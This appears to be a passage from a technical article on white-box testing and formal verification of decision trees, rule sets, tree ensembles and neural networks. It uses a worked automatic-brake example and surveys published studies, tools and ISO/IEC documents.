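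Researchers in Brazil have tried three of these methods on real data. *On Using Decision Tree Coverage Criteria for Testing Machine Learning Models* (Santos, Silveira and colleagues, 2021) introduced leaf coverage and boundary tests for learned trees and evaluated them on 12 public datasets. The 2023 mutation study also used 12 datasets. *Advancing Test Data Selection by Leveraging Decision Tree Structures* (Silveira, Durelli and colleagues, 2025) compared all three methods on 16 datasets, covering subjects such as heart disease, oil spills and forged banknotes.

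In each study, the researchers trained a decision tree on a dataset and used it to choose tests. For leaf coverage, they picked one row of data for each leaf. For boundary tests, they created new inputs near the thresholds. For mutation testing, they searched the data for rows that killed the mutants.

They then ran these tests on a different model, a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new case the most common class among the *k* most similar training cases. The baseline was standard ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the other nine.

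The table shows the classifier's average accuracy on each kind of test.

| Study | Datasets | Leaf tests | Boundary tests | Mutation tests | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santos and colleagues, 2021 | 12 | 57% | 53% | – | 84% |
| Silveira and colleagues, 2023 | 12 | – | – | 61% | 83% |
| Silveira and colleagues, 2025 | 16 | 61% | 54% | 65% | 85% |

The researchers call a set of tests more effective if the model scores worse on it. By that standard, all three methods beat cross-validation. The test sets were also small. In the 2025 study, the median mutation test set had 34 cases, and the researchers needed a median of about 7% of a dataset.

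They had expected mutation tests to do best, but the classifier's average accuracy was lowest on the boundary tests. They attribute this to boundary tests containing new inputs, whereas the other two methods select existing ones. The difference between boundary and mutation tests was statistically significant for only one of four measures, precision (the share of cases assigned to a class that belong to it).

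The 2025 study created 12,333 mutants, and its tests killed a median of 79% of them. As in the brake example, the mutants with "<" instead of "≤" survived in every tree, because no row of data lay exactly on a threshold.

These results are weaker evidence for white-box testing than they appear. The researchers derived the tests from the trees but never looked for faults in the trees themselves. A low score also doesn't mean that the tests found new faults, because the tests may contain a larger share of difficult cases.

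The mammography dataset, for example, has 10,923 cases in one class and 260 in the other, so a model that always predicts the larger class is right 98% of the time. The classifier scored 99% in cross-validation and 63% on the leaf tests. A tree needs many of its leaves to separate the rare cases from the common ones, so a set with one test per leaf probably contains a far higher proportion of borderline cases than the full dataset.

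The boundary tests also lack a reliable oracle. Silveira's example, based on a standard dataset of iris flowers, uses a petal 5.335 cm long and 1.925 cm wide, which are the tree's thresholds plus 10%. The expected species is the tree's own prediction. No botanist has identified the species of this invented flower, so if the classifier predicts a different one, either model could be wrong.

The results also varied widely between datasets. On the banknote dataset, the classifier got every leaf test right but only 48% of the boundary tests. On a cancer dataset, it got 97% of the boundary tests right, compared with 88% in cross-validation.

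The three studies show that testers can use a tree to find difficult cases in a dataset with little effort. None of them planted known faults in trees and compared tests chosen from the tree's structure with an equal number chosen from the requirements.

In *Property-based Testing for Machine Learning Models* (2024), Durelli, Monteiro and colleagues generate many tests for each leaf instead of one. Their tool turns the path to a leaf into a range for each input, fills in missing limits from the training data, and draws random inputs from those ranges. It also produces an assertion, a statement that the program checks for every input. In one iris example, the petal width is between 0.80 and 1.65 cm, the petal length is at most 4.95 cm, and the assertion is that the model predicts "versicolor". They use these tests on other models, which the tree imitates in a readable form.

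A tester could apply the same method to the brake tree itself, but would need a different assertion, because the tree will always pass one that only repeats the leaf's output, "no brake". If the assertion instead states the requirement that the component may leave the brake off only when v is no larger than x, a hundred random inputs from the far-fast leaf have a 96% chance of exposing the fault.

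### Conflicts, gaps and redundancy in rule sets

A rule set can have faults that a tree can't have. Every input to a tree reaches exactly one leaf, so there is always one output. Rules can overlap or leave inputs uncovered, especially if an algorithm learns them one at a time. Suppose the brake component uses these two rules instead of the tree:

- If x ≤ 20 and v > 4, brake.
- If v ≤ 18, do not brake.

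At a gap x of 10 metres and a closing speed v of 10 m/s, both rules apply and give opposite outputs. This conflict affects all inputs with x ≤ 20 and 4 < v ≤ 18. The rule set is also incomplete, because neither rule applies when the gap is above 20 metres and the speed is above 18 m/s. The uncovered inputs include dangerous cases such as (25, 30), where a collision is 0.83 seconds away.

Adding a rule to brake if x ≤ 10 and v > 4 would be redundant, because the rule for x ≤ 20 already covers all these cases with the same output. The broader rule "subsumes" the narrower one. *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* explains that software can detect subsumption from the form of the rules alone. Its example is two rules with the same conclusion, one of which has an extra condition.

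These checks come from the expert systems of the 1980s, which gave advice based on rules written with the help of human specialists. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982), in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, describe a program that checked the rules of ONCOCIN, a system that advised doctors at Stanford on cancer patients in experimental treatment programmes. They wanted to find errors before the system was ready to run, and they note that even hundreds of test runs can rarely guarantee that a set of rules has no errors.

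Their program collected all the rules that determined the same value and listed every combination of their conditions. For example, the dose of the drug cytoxan depended on whether the patient's blood counts allowed a full dose, whether this was the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it was the first cycle since significant radiation. These three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations. The program found two conflicting rules for one combination, two redundant rules for another, and no rule for two more.

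For each missing rule, the program could draft the rule in English with the conditions filled in and the dose left blank. A specialist had to decide whether those conditions could occur together and what the dose should be.

Suwa and colleagues describe several kinds of inconsistency but regard only conflict as certain to be an error. Two redundant rules may cause no trouble until somebody changes one and forgets the other. But in a system where rules contribute points towards a conclusion, redundant rules count the same evidence twice. The same would happen in a learned rule set whose rules vote on the output.

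Other programs followed, such as CHECK. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1987) reports that CHECK helped find gaps that both the specialist and the engineer had overlooked. *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification* (Preece and Shinghal, 1994) treats conflicts, gaps and redundant rules as "anomalies", symptoms of probable errors that a person still has to examine.

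#### Ordered lists and default rules

Many learned rule sets avoid conflicts by putting the rules in a fixed order, so that the first rule that applies determines the output. In the example, the component brakes at (10, 10) if the braking rule comes first, but not if the rule for v ≤ 18 does. The requirement allows either there, because the time to collision is exactly 1 second. At (10, 12), with 0.83 seconds left, putting the rule for v ≤ 18 first is dangerous because the component doesn't brake.

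An ordered list is harder to read than it looks, because each rule applies only if no earlier rule did. When the braking rule comes first, "if v ≤ 18, do not brake" means "if v ≤ 18 and not (x ≤ 20 and v > 4), do not brake". To understand the fiftieth rule, a reviewer has to keep the previous 49 in mind.

A default rule closes the gaps in a rule set by giving an output whenever no other rule applies. ONCOCIN had such rules and tried them last. With the braking rule first and "do not brake" as the default, the two-rule component fails for every input with 20 < x < v ≤ 40. These inputs form a triangle four times as large as the faulty one in the tree. With "brake" as the default, the component always meets the requirement, but it also brakes at a gap of 100 metres and a closing speed of 19 m/s, when a collision is still more than 5 seconds away.

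Either default makes the rule set formally complete, so a check for gaps finds none. A careful tester would therefore run the check without the default rule and ask an expert about each region the default covers.

#### Why gaps are harder to find than conflicts

Conflicts between two rules are easy to detect, even with many inputs. If each rule gives a range for each input, two rules overlap exactly when their ranges overlap for every input. A set of 100 rules has 4,950 pairs, which a computer can compare almost instantly.

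To find a region that no rule covers, software has to consider all the rules together. The obvious method is to divide the input space at every threshold and check each piece. The two brake rules have one threshold for the gap and two for the speed, which makes 2 × 3 = 6 pieces. With 30 inputs and one threshold for each, there are 2³⁰ pieces, or more than a billion, and perhaps only one of them is uncovered.

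Algorithms can often skip most of these pieces, but no known method is fast in every case. Deciding whether a set of rules covers all inputs is coNP-complete, as is deciding whether particular input values fix the output of a neural network. In this respect, rule sets are harder to analyse than decision trees, though people tend to consider them equally transparent.

The rules of expert systems were also harder to check because the conclusion of one rule could be a condition of the next. Preece and Shinghal estimate the number of paths through such a system as b^d, where *b* is the average number of conditions in a rule and *d* is the average length of a chain. The full check is intractable in the worst case, but they ran it on five real systems. It took seconds or minutes on four of them and hours on the fifth, a fault-diagnosis system for Bell Canada. Learned rules usually lead directly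 from the inputs to the output, so they avoid the chains, but they are still difficult to check when there are many inputs.

A rule set without conflicts, gaps or redundant rules can still be wrong. If an engineer rewrites the five leaves of the brake tree as five rules, the rules will pass all three checks, but the car still won't brake at (32, 40).

### When trees become too large or too obscure to read

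The brake tree is small because it is inaccurate. The true boundary between braking and not braking is the diagonal line v = x, but each check in the tree compares a single input with a threshold, so the tree can only approximate the diagonal with steps. A tree could meet the requirement without ever braking at a speed more than 1 m/s too low by dividing the gaps from 5 to 40 metres into 35 bands, each with its own speed threshold. That tree would have 71 leaves, even though the rule itself can be stated in one short sentence.

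An engineer could avoid this by giving the algorithm the ratio x/v as an extra input. The perfect tree would then have one check and two leaves. This works only if somebody already knows which combination of inputs is relevant, in which case there may be little reason to train a model.

Trees learned from real data quickly become too large for anyone to review. For a 2025 study, Silveira and colleagues chose simple datasets that would produce small trees. The median tree had 25 leaves, but the largest had 1,081. A reviewer who spent one minute on each leaf would need 18 hours and would have to remember how the leaves relate to each other. Software can still measure leaf coverage and compare all 1,081 leaves with a written requirement in a moment, but reviewers lose the chance to object to something that no requirement mentions.

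Retraining can invalidate an earlier review of a tree, even a small one. Common tree-growing algorithms choose the best first check, then the best check for each resulting group, and never reconsider an earlier choice. Suppose x ≤ 20 and v ≤ 18 separate the recorded cases almost equally well. A few new recordings may change which one the algorithm chooses first, and every later check then applies to a different group of cases.

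The new tree may give nearly the same outputs as the old one but share no leaves with it. A reviewer has to start over, and tests that reached every leaf of the old tree may miss several leaves of the new one. The individual tests remain useful, because the correct output for a gap of 25 metres and a closing speed of 30 m/s doesn't depend on the tree. Software can repeat the leaf-by-leaf check with no extra work.

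Even a small tree is hard to judge by reading it if its inputs mean nothing to the reader. A tree that works on camera images might check whether pixel 417 is brighter than 0.6 and pixel 86 is darker than 0.3. A reader can follow these steps but can't tell whether they are a good reason to brake. The leaf-by-leaf check doesn't help either, because no engineer can translate "brake for a pedestrian" into a range of brightness for each pixel. A person has to look at each picture to decide whether the car should have braked.

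## Can a random forest be tested from the inside?

A reviewer can read every tree in a random forest and still not know what the forest does. An input reaches one leaf in each tree, and the output depends on the combination of those leaves.

An example forest for the automatic brake has three small trees, where *x* is again the gap in metres and *v* is the closing speed in metres per second. The component brakes if at least two trees vote to brake.

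- Tree A votes to brake if x ≤ 20.
- Tree B votes to brake if v > 18.
- Tree C votes to brake if x ≤ 40.

The component must brake whenever v is numerically greater than x. Tree A alone fails at a gap of 25 metres and a speed of 30 m/s, and tree B alone fails at 10 metres and 12 m/s. A reviewer who checked the trees one by one would reject both, yet the forest meets the requirement everywhere:

| Gap | v ≤ 18 | v > 18 |
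|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 20 | Brake (A, C) | Brake (A, B, C) |
| 20 < x ≤ 40 | No brake (C) | Brake (B, C) |
| x > 40 | No brake (none) | No brake (B) |

The letters show which trees vote to brake. Three trees with two leaves each would give eight leaf combinations, but only these six can occur, because a gap can't be both at most 20 metres and above 40 metres.

### How many combinations a forest has

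A forest of 100 trees with 16 leaves each has 16¹⁰⁰ possible leaf combinations, or about 10¹²⁰, but most can't occur because they require contradictory conditions. A tree with 16 leaves has 15 splits, so the forest has at most 1,500 thresholds. These divide the input space into cells. All inputs in a cell reach the same leaves, so the number of combinations that can occur is at most the number of cells.

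With two inputs and 750 thresholds for each, there are 751 × 751 = 564,001 cells, which a computer can check one by one in moments. With 30 inputs, as in the airbag data, and 50 thresholds for each, there are 51³⁰ cells, or about 10⁵¹, far too many to check this way.

Leaf coverage is even weaker for a forest than for a single tree. Every test reaches one leaf in each tree, so 16 well-chosen tests might reach all 1,600 leaves while trying only 16 combinations of leaves. In the brake forest, two tests reach all six leaves, one with a gap of 10 metres at 30 m/s and the other with a gap of 60 metres at 10 m/s. If the threshold in tree C were 30 metres instead of 40, the same two tests would still reach every leaf and pass, but the car wouldn't brake at a gap of 32 metres and 40 m/s, when a collision is 0.8 seconds away.

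### Why no method is fast for every forest

Software can skip many of these cells, but probably not in every case. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) proved this in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* for tree ensembles, models that combine many trees. These include random forests and gradient-boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Each leaf holds a number, and the model answers "yes" if the numbers from all the trees add up to more than zero. A forest's vote works the same way if "yes" counts as +1 and "no" as −1.

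Software can easily check whether any input makes a single tree answer "yes", because it only has to look for a positive leaf. The same question is NP-complete for an ensemble of trees.

The proof turns a logical formula into an ensemble. The formula is true only if all its clauses, such as "a or not b or c", are true. Each clause becomes a tree that checks its three variables in turn. Only one path makes the clause false, which in this example is the path where a is false, b is true and c is false. The leaf at the end of that path has the value −m, where m is the number of clauses, and the other leaves have the value +1.

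With 13 clauses, the trees' outputs add up to 13 if every clause is true, and to at most 12 − 13 = −1 if any clause is false. The ensemble can therefore answer "yes" exactly when some setting of the variables makes the whole formula true. Deciding whether such a setting exists is the hard problem that neural networks can also encode.

Each of these trees has only four leaves, so the difficulty comes from combining the trees, not from their size. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* shows more generally that checking whether certain input values guarantee an output is quick for one tree but coNP-complete for an ensemble, even if the trees have a small fixed size and take a majority vote.

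Using fewer trees does help. If the number of trees is fixed, software can answer most of the questions in the analysis in polynomial time, because *k* trees with *m* leaves each have at most m^k combinations of leaves. Three trees with 1,000 leaves each have up to a billion combinations, while 100 trees with four leaves each have up to about 10⁶⁰. The paper therefore recommends a few deep trees over many shallow ones. However, a reviewer can read a tree with four leaves but not one with 1,000. The recommendation also doesn't apply to ensembles of linear models, where the questions are hard even with two models.

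These results describe the worst case. The ensembles that training produces may be easier, and several tools rely on that.

### Going through the reachable combinations

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, describe a tool called VoTE, which lists the leaf combinations that can occur:

1. VoTE follows a path through the first tree to a leaf and records the range of inputs that reach it.
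2. It carries this range into the next tree. If no input in the range can take a branch, VoTE drops the branch, along with every combination that would have continued from there.
3. After the last tree, it adds up the leaf values and checks the requirement for the remaining range. If the requirement fails, that range is a counterexample.

In the brake forest, once VoTE has taken the branch x ≤ 20 in tree A, it drops the branch x > 40 in tree C.

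VoTE was tried on models with six inputs that predict whether two moving vehicles will collide. For each of 3,000 test cases, it checked whether changing the normalized inputs by up to 0.05 could make the prediction wrong. This took 56 seconds for a forest of 20 trees with a depth of 10 (at most ten decisions on any path), and 42 minutes for 25 trees with a depth of 20. Training the larger forest on noisier data gave it fuller trees, and the check then took almost 15 hours.

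The original version of the larger forest was right on 94.5% of the test cases, but that score does not measure how often its prediction could change within the surrounding range. The prediction stayed the same throughout that range for only 29.6% of the test cases. Not every change is a fault, since a small shift in position can turn a near miss into a crash.

VoTE failed on images of handwritten digits, which have 784 inputs, one for each pixel. Trees rarely check the same pixels, so there are few contradictory combinations to drop. VoTE could list all the combinations for four trees, but Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani stopped the five-tree run after 72 hours.

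It could check larger ensembles when the changes to an image were limited to slight changes in brightness within a five-by-five-pixel window. Two of these models support the case for fewer, deeper trees. An ensemble of 300 boosted trees with a depth of 5 and one of 50 trees with a depth of 10 were both 95.7% accurate, but the first took 1,551 seconds to check and the second took 159.

Some requirements can be checked without the full list. VoTE can add up the lowest leaf value in each tree, and then the highest, to get a range that must contain the ensemble's output. If every value in that range is acceptable, VoTE has proved the requirement. The range is valid even if no single input reaches all of the lowest or all of the highest leaves, but it may then be too wide to show whether the requirement holds.

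In *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2021) present a later version of VoTE that calculates this range first and splits the inputs further only where the range is inconclusive. They applied it to ten requirements for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, which other researchers had verified for neural networks.

### Looking for overlapping boxes

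*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) treats each leaf as a box that gives a range for every input feature. The same example can reach leaves in different trees only if their boxes overlap.

Software doesn't have to test every group of boxes for a common region, because boxes that all overlap in pairs always have one. For a single input, the highest lower limit must be below the lowest upper limit, or the two boxes with those limits wouldn't overlap. Any value between these limits lies in every box, and the same argument applies to each input separately. (Circles don't have this property, since three circles can overlap in pairs without sharing a point.)

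The software can therefore build a graph with a dot for every leaf and a line between any two leaves from different trees whose boxes overlap. A combination of leaves, one from each tree, can occur exactly when all its dots are connected to each other, forming a clique. For *K* trees with at most *n* leaves each and *d* inputs, the exact search takes time on the order of n^K or (2Kn)^d, whichever is smaller, so it is practical only with few trees or few inputs.

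For larger ensembles, Chen and colleagues merge the trees in small groups and compute a bound on the output instead of its exact maximum or minimum. Suppose a model has two boosted trees and brakes if their sum is positive. The first gives +3 if x ≤ 20 and −2 otherwise. The second gives +1 if x > 40 and −4 otherwise. Adding the highest leaf of each tree gives an upper bound of 4, which doesn't rule out braking. But no value of x reaches both leaves. Merging the trees gives three ranges of x, with sums of −1, −6 and −1, which proves that the model never brakes.

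With more trees, the software adds up the highest value from each merged group. Merging more groups tightens the bound, but merging all of them takes exponential time again.

This method calculates how far the inputs of a given case can move before the decision might change. On a model with 300 boosted trees of depth 8 and 28 inputs from particle physics, it took 1.3 seconds per case. An exact method by Kantchelian and colleagues, which translates the ensemble into linear constraints for a general-purpose solver, took 68 minutes.

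On average, the faster method guaranteed that the decision wouldn't change if each input moved by less than 0.22% of its range, while the exact limit was 0.28%. On a dataset of spam web pages, the guaranteed limit was only 66% of the exact one.

These checks cover only inputs close to one known case, which rules out most of the forest's leaves from the start. A requirement such as "never fire the airbag in a mild crash" covers a much larger part of the input space.

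### Following the most promising combination

Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, address these wider questions with the tool Veritas, which looks for the highest output an ensemble can give within chosen input ranges. Like VoTE, it builds up combinations one tree at a time, but it always extends the one with the highest score. The score is the sum of the leaf values chosen so far, plus the highest value still reachable in each remaining tree.

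Veritas never scores a combination too low, so the first one it completes gives the true maximum output. If time runs out before then, the highest score is still an upper bound on the output. A second setting gives less weight to the estimate for the remaining trees, which helps Veritas find complete combinations sooner. Each complete combination corresponds to real inputs with a known output.

If the output must stay below zero, an upper bound on the output that is below zero proves the requirement, and an input with a positive output refutes it. If Veritas finds neither within the time limit, the test is inconclusive.

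Devos and colleagues generated 360 random problems for each combination of dataset and number of trees, with a limit of 30 seconds and 4 GB of memory per problem. The table shows how often Veritas found the exact maximum.

| Dataset | Inputs | 25 trees | 50 trees | 100 trees | 200 trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 10 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 87% |
| Forest cover types | 54 | 100% | 98% | 81% | 46% |
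| Higgs boson data | 33 | 75% | 50% | 25% | 14% |
| Insurance claims | 130 | 86% | 44% | 14% | 10% |

On the Higgs data, the share also fell as the trees got deeper, from 78% at a depth of 3 to 7.5% at a depth of 8. But checking a safety requirement rarely takes the exact maximum, so Veritas may be able to check more requirements than the table suggests.

The search can also produce test cases that people can judge. One model used 100 trees to predict a YouTube video's views from the words in its title and description. Veritas found that adding "album", "video" and "remix" to "epic" and "challenge" raised the prediction by almost five orders of magnitude. A tester can question a jump of that size without reading any of the trees.

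### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) provides the most direct check of engineering requirements. Lateral spreading is the sideways movement of the ground in an earthquake. Kumar trained a model of 100 boosted trees, with 2,380 leaves in total, on data from 7,291 sites in Christchurch, New Zealand. Its four inputs are groundwater depth, ground slope, the strength of the shaking, and the distance to the nearest free face, such as a river bank.

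Kumar wrote four requirements, including that stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk. The method translates the trees into nested if-then-else expressions, adds the negation of a requirement, and passes both to an SMT solver. This program decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. If they can't, the requirement is proved for the whole stated input range.

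The model was 82.5% accurate but violated all four requirements, and the solver found each violation within a second. One requirement was that the model must not predict spreading at sites with very weak shaking that are more than 2.5 km from a free face. The data contained only four such sites, so a normal test set was unlikely to expose the fault. Another requirement ruled out spreading where the groundwater is more than 5 metres deep, but the model predicted it with 91% confidence for an input with groundwater at 5.65 metres.

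Kumar then retrained the model so that stronger shaking could only raise the risk. The solver proved that the new model met this requirement, but the model still failed the other three, and its accuracy fell to 69.3%. The proof took 480 seconds for the whole ensemble but 0.6 seconds when the solver checked the trees separately. If no tree's value falls as the shaking increases, the sum can't fall either. Checking trees one by one can therefore prove some requirements, even though a fault in one tree doesn't imply a fault in the ensemble.

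Kumar also tested an explainable boosting machine, which is designed for people to interpret. It adds up a separate curve for each input and a few terms for pairs of inputs, so engineers can plot every part. It violated the four requirements as well, but it was harder for the solver to analyze, and finding one of the violations took 1,331 seconds.

This was a favourable case because there were only four inputs. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) addressed a harder question with more inputs. Their tool, XCount, estimates how many cells of the input space are sensitive, meaning that a small change in chosen inputs can shift the output by more than a set amount.

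In their small example, two trees together have two thresholds for each of two inputs, which gives nine cells, two of them sensitive. Cells differ in size and some may never occur in practice, so the share of real cases at risk could differ from two ninths.

XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 problems, just under half, with a limit of 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory per problem. The next best tool solved 721. The problems had 10 to 100 trees with depths of 3 to 6. Kumar cites work by Varshney and colleagues that handles ensembles of 800 trees on the narrower question of whether changes to chosen inputs can alter the output at all.

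Most of these experiments used boosted trees, so their results make random forests look easier to verify than they are. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports that random forests took about ten times as long to verify as boosted trees, and that the time grew exponentially with model size.

### Which kind of black box is a forest?

Software can test a random forest as a white box, using its thresholds and leaves to find faults or prove requirements without anyone understanding the whole model. Wachenfeld and Winner rightly say that testers can hardly interpret random forests, although they call them black boxes for that reason.

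How much this helps depends on the forest. An airbag model with 30 inputs would have about as many inputs as the Higgs data, and Veritas found the exact maximum in only a quarter of the Higgs problems with 100 trees. Engineers who want a proof would be wise to limit the number of trees and inputs before training.

They also have to write down what the forest must do, because a solver checks only written requirements. But the solver can return a specific crash in which the airbag fires when it shouldn't, and a crash expert can judge that case without knowing how the forest reached its decision.

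## What does structural coverage tell a tester about a neural network?

A neural network has units rather than leaves, and researchers have proposed many ways to measure how thoroughly a set of tests exercises them. These measures show how much a tester can do with access to a model's internals but no understanding of them.

A tiny invented network for the automatic brake has two ReLU units, A and B. As before, *x* is the gap in metres, *v* is the closing speed in metres per second, and the component must brake whenever *v* numerically exceeds *x*.

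```
a = max(0, v - x)      (unit A)
b = max(0, x - 30)     (unit B)
brake if a - b > 0
```

Unit A is on (its output is above zero) exactly when the car must brake. Unit B is on at gaps above 30 metres and counts against braking. A network might learn a unit like B from recordings with few emergencies at long range.

The network meets the requirement at gaps of up to 30 metres. At longer gaps, B can outweigh A. With a gap of 38 metres and a closing speed of 40 m/s, a is 2 and b is 8, so the car doesn't brake, although a collision is 0.95 seconds away. The faulty inputs form a triangle with (gap, speed) corners at (30, 30), (35, 40) and (40, 40).

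### Why ordinary code coverage says almost nothing

Every input runs all three lines of this program, so a single test gives 100% line coverage. MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change a decision, and here that takes only two tests, one that triggers braking and one that doesn't.

Even a large network's code multiplies and adds numbers in the same order for every input. The weights hold what the network has learned, and the code reads them in as data. If an engineer replaced all the weights with random numbers, the same test would still cover every line.

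In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) measured line coverage for 15 networks that recognized digits and photographs, steered cars or detected malicious software. Ten randomly chosen inputs gave 100% line coverage for every network, and one input was enough for most of the networks. Code coverage can still help testers find mistakes in the program around a network, such as a wrong conversion from feet to metres.

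### Counting active units

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a substitute ("neuron" is another word for a unit). It is the share of units whose output exceeds a threshold *t* for at least one test:

NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

T is the set of tests, N is the set of units, and out(n, x) is the output of unit n for input x. Setting the threshold to zero amounts to treating every ReLU as an "if" statement and requiring a test that takes the "on" branch.

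In the brake network, a test at (10, 12) turns on A and a test at (50, 30) turns on B. Together the two tests reach 100% neuron coverage. The network correctly brakes in the first test and correctly does not brake in the second, so neither test reveals the fault.

Coverage was lower at first in real networks. With a threshold of 0.75 on outputs rescaled to between 0 and 1, the ten random inputs covered at most 34% of the units in any of the 15 networks, and at most 1.5% in the three that classified photographs. But software can raise coverage quickly by searching for inputs that activate uncovered units. For those three networks, DeepXplore started with 35 images and reached full coverage in about 45 seconds, excluding the fully connected layers, where some units are very hard to activate.

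Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, wanted a finer measure than "on" or "off". They record the lowest and highest output of each unit on the training data and divide this range into *k* equal sections. The k-multisection coverage of a set of tests is

KMNC(T, k) = Σₙ (number of sections of unit n that T reaches) / (k × |N|)

Suppose that A's output ranged from 0 to 20 on the training data and B's from 0 to 60. With four sections per unit, there are eight sections to cover. The two tests above reach the lowest section of A and the lowest two of B, which makes 3 out of 8, or 37.5%. Five more tests complete the set:

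| Test (x, v) | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 12) | 2 | 0 | Brake |
| (10, 17) | 7 | 0 | Brake |
| (10, 22) | 12 | 0 | Brake |
| (10, 27) | 17 | 0 | Brake |
| (50, 30) | 0 | 20 | No brake |
| (70, 30) | 0 | 40 | No brake |
| (80, 30) | 0 | 50 | No brake |

All seven outputs are correct, so the tests miss the fault. More sections would require more tests but still wouldn't reveal it, because the fault occurs only when A and B are on together, which never happens in these tests.

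Ma and colleagues also look for outputs outside the training range, in what they call the corner-case region. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines strong neuron activation coverage as the share of units that some test pushes above their training maximum. A test at (10, 35) raises A to 25 and one at (95, 10) raises B to 65, which gives 100% coverage, again with two correct outputs. Neuron boundary coverage also counts unit outputs below the training minimum. A ReLU can't output less than zero, so if a unit's training minimum is zero, no test can reach its lower corner and 100% coverage is impossible.

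### Combinations of units

Random forests have the same problem, because tests can reach every leaf of every tree and still miss the dangerous combination of leaves. A tester could instead require tests to cover every on-off combination of units. The brake network has four such combinations. Half of the inputs that turn on both A and B trigger the fault, so a random test of that combination has an even chance of revealing it. A network with 100 units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Some can't occur, but the rest are still too many to test.

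Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, look for a middle way. They consider neuron coverage too weak because a few training inputs may be enough for 100%, and they adapt MC/DC to pairs of units in neighbouring layers. The unit in the earlier layer plays the role of the condition and the unit in the later layer that of the decision. For sign-sign coverage, a tester needs two inputs for each pair, such that

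1. the condition unit switches between on and off,
2. every other unit in its layer stays as it was, and
3. the decision unit switches too.

The brake network's output decision switches when the car brakes for one input and not for the other. The tests (32, 40) and (32, 10) cover the pair of unit A and the output. From the first test to the second, A switches off, unit B stays on, and the output changes from "brake" to "no brake". Both outputs are correct.

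For B and the output, the tester has to find a case in which B alone changes the decision. This is possible only when A is on, because the car never brakes when A is off. The tests (28, 38) and (38, 40) meet the conditions, and the second exposes the fault. Any test that completes this pair must lie in the faulty triangle, so a tester can't reach 100% sign-sign coverage of this network without finding the fault.

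That is an advantage over neuron coverage, but the example is unusually favourable because the network has one faulty connection and the measure examines exactly that connection. In a larger network, one unit may change another unit's decision as it should, and a tester cannot tell from that change whether the network's final output is right.

The measure also requires a lot of computation when layers are large. Two neighbouring layers with 1,000 units each have a million pairs, and each pair needs two inputs that switch one unit but not the other 999. Sun and colleagues therefore let testers group units, and they use linear programming or gradient search to construct the inputs.

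They add three related measures for changes that sign-sign coverage misses. One covers cases where the decision switches even though no unit in the layer before it does. For example, from (32, 40) to (39, 40), A and B both stay on, but a falls from 8 to 1 and b rises from 2 to 9, so the car wrongly stops braking.

Other researchers have tried to limit the number of combinations by choosing which ones matter. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes measures that sort a layer's outputs into clusters and count combinations of clusters. It also describes measures that use weights or gradients to select paths through the network.

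### Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

Kim (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, compares a test with the training data instead of counting units. The idea is that a good test should be surprising to the network, but not excessively so. Software records the outputs of the chosen units for an input *x* as a list called the activation trace, α(x). One version of the measure estimates how likely such a trace is, given the traces of the training data. The other uses distances:

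surprise(x) = ‖α(x) − α(x_a)‖ / ‖α(x_a) − α(x_b)‖

Here x_a is the training example whose trace is closest to that of x, among examples of the class the network assigns to x. The example x_b is the one from any other class whose trace is closest to that of x_a. A high value means that the network's internal state for x is far from any state it had for that class in training, compared with the usual distance between classes.

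Suppose the brake network's training data had only two recordings, (10, 12) with the trace (2, 0) and (35, 20) with the trace (0, 5). The network brakes for the first and not for the second. The faulty case (38, 40) has the trace (2, 8) and the output "no brake". Its trace is √13, or 3.6, from (0, 5), and the two recordings' traces are √29, or 5.4, apart. Its surprise is the ratio of these distances, 0.67.

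A gap of 40 metres at 20 m/s has the trace (0, 10) and a surprise of 0.93. This input is more surprising than the faulty one, but the network is right to leave the brake off because a collision is 2 seconds away. Surprise measures how unfamiliar an input is, so a high value does not show that the output is wrong.

Surprise has no upper limit, so Kim turns it into a coverage measure by setting a lower and an upper bound, dividing the range between them into buckets, and measuring the share of buckets that the tests reach. Kim also used surprise to select inputs for retraining and reports that this improved accuracy by up to 77.5% on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model give a wrong output. This result shows that surprise can help developers choose training data, but not that a set of tests with higher surprise coverage finds more of a finished model's faults.

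### What the ISO/IEC documents list

*Software and systems engineering* (ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, 2020), a technical report on testing AI-based systems from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, includes several of these measures. Its chapter on white-box testing of neural networks lists neuron, threshold, sign change, value change, sign-sign and layer coverage, but not surprise adequacy. A separate clause covers the measures' effectiveness. Because the document is a technical report, it describes the state of the art and doesn't require anyone to use the measures it lists.

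ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), technical specification TS 42119-2, covers much of the same ground as the 2020 report but is more cautious about structure. It assigns structure-based techniques to unit testing, where they apply to pieces of code below the model level "rather than the model as a whole". A separate test level for the model focuses on whether it performs acceptably in its intended use. The specification still includes a clause on specialist coverage measures. ISO still lists the 2020 report as published, with its review closed, so the newer document has not formally replaced it.

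### Do tests with higher coverage find more faults?

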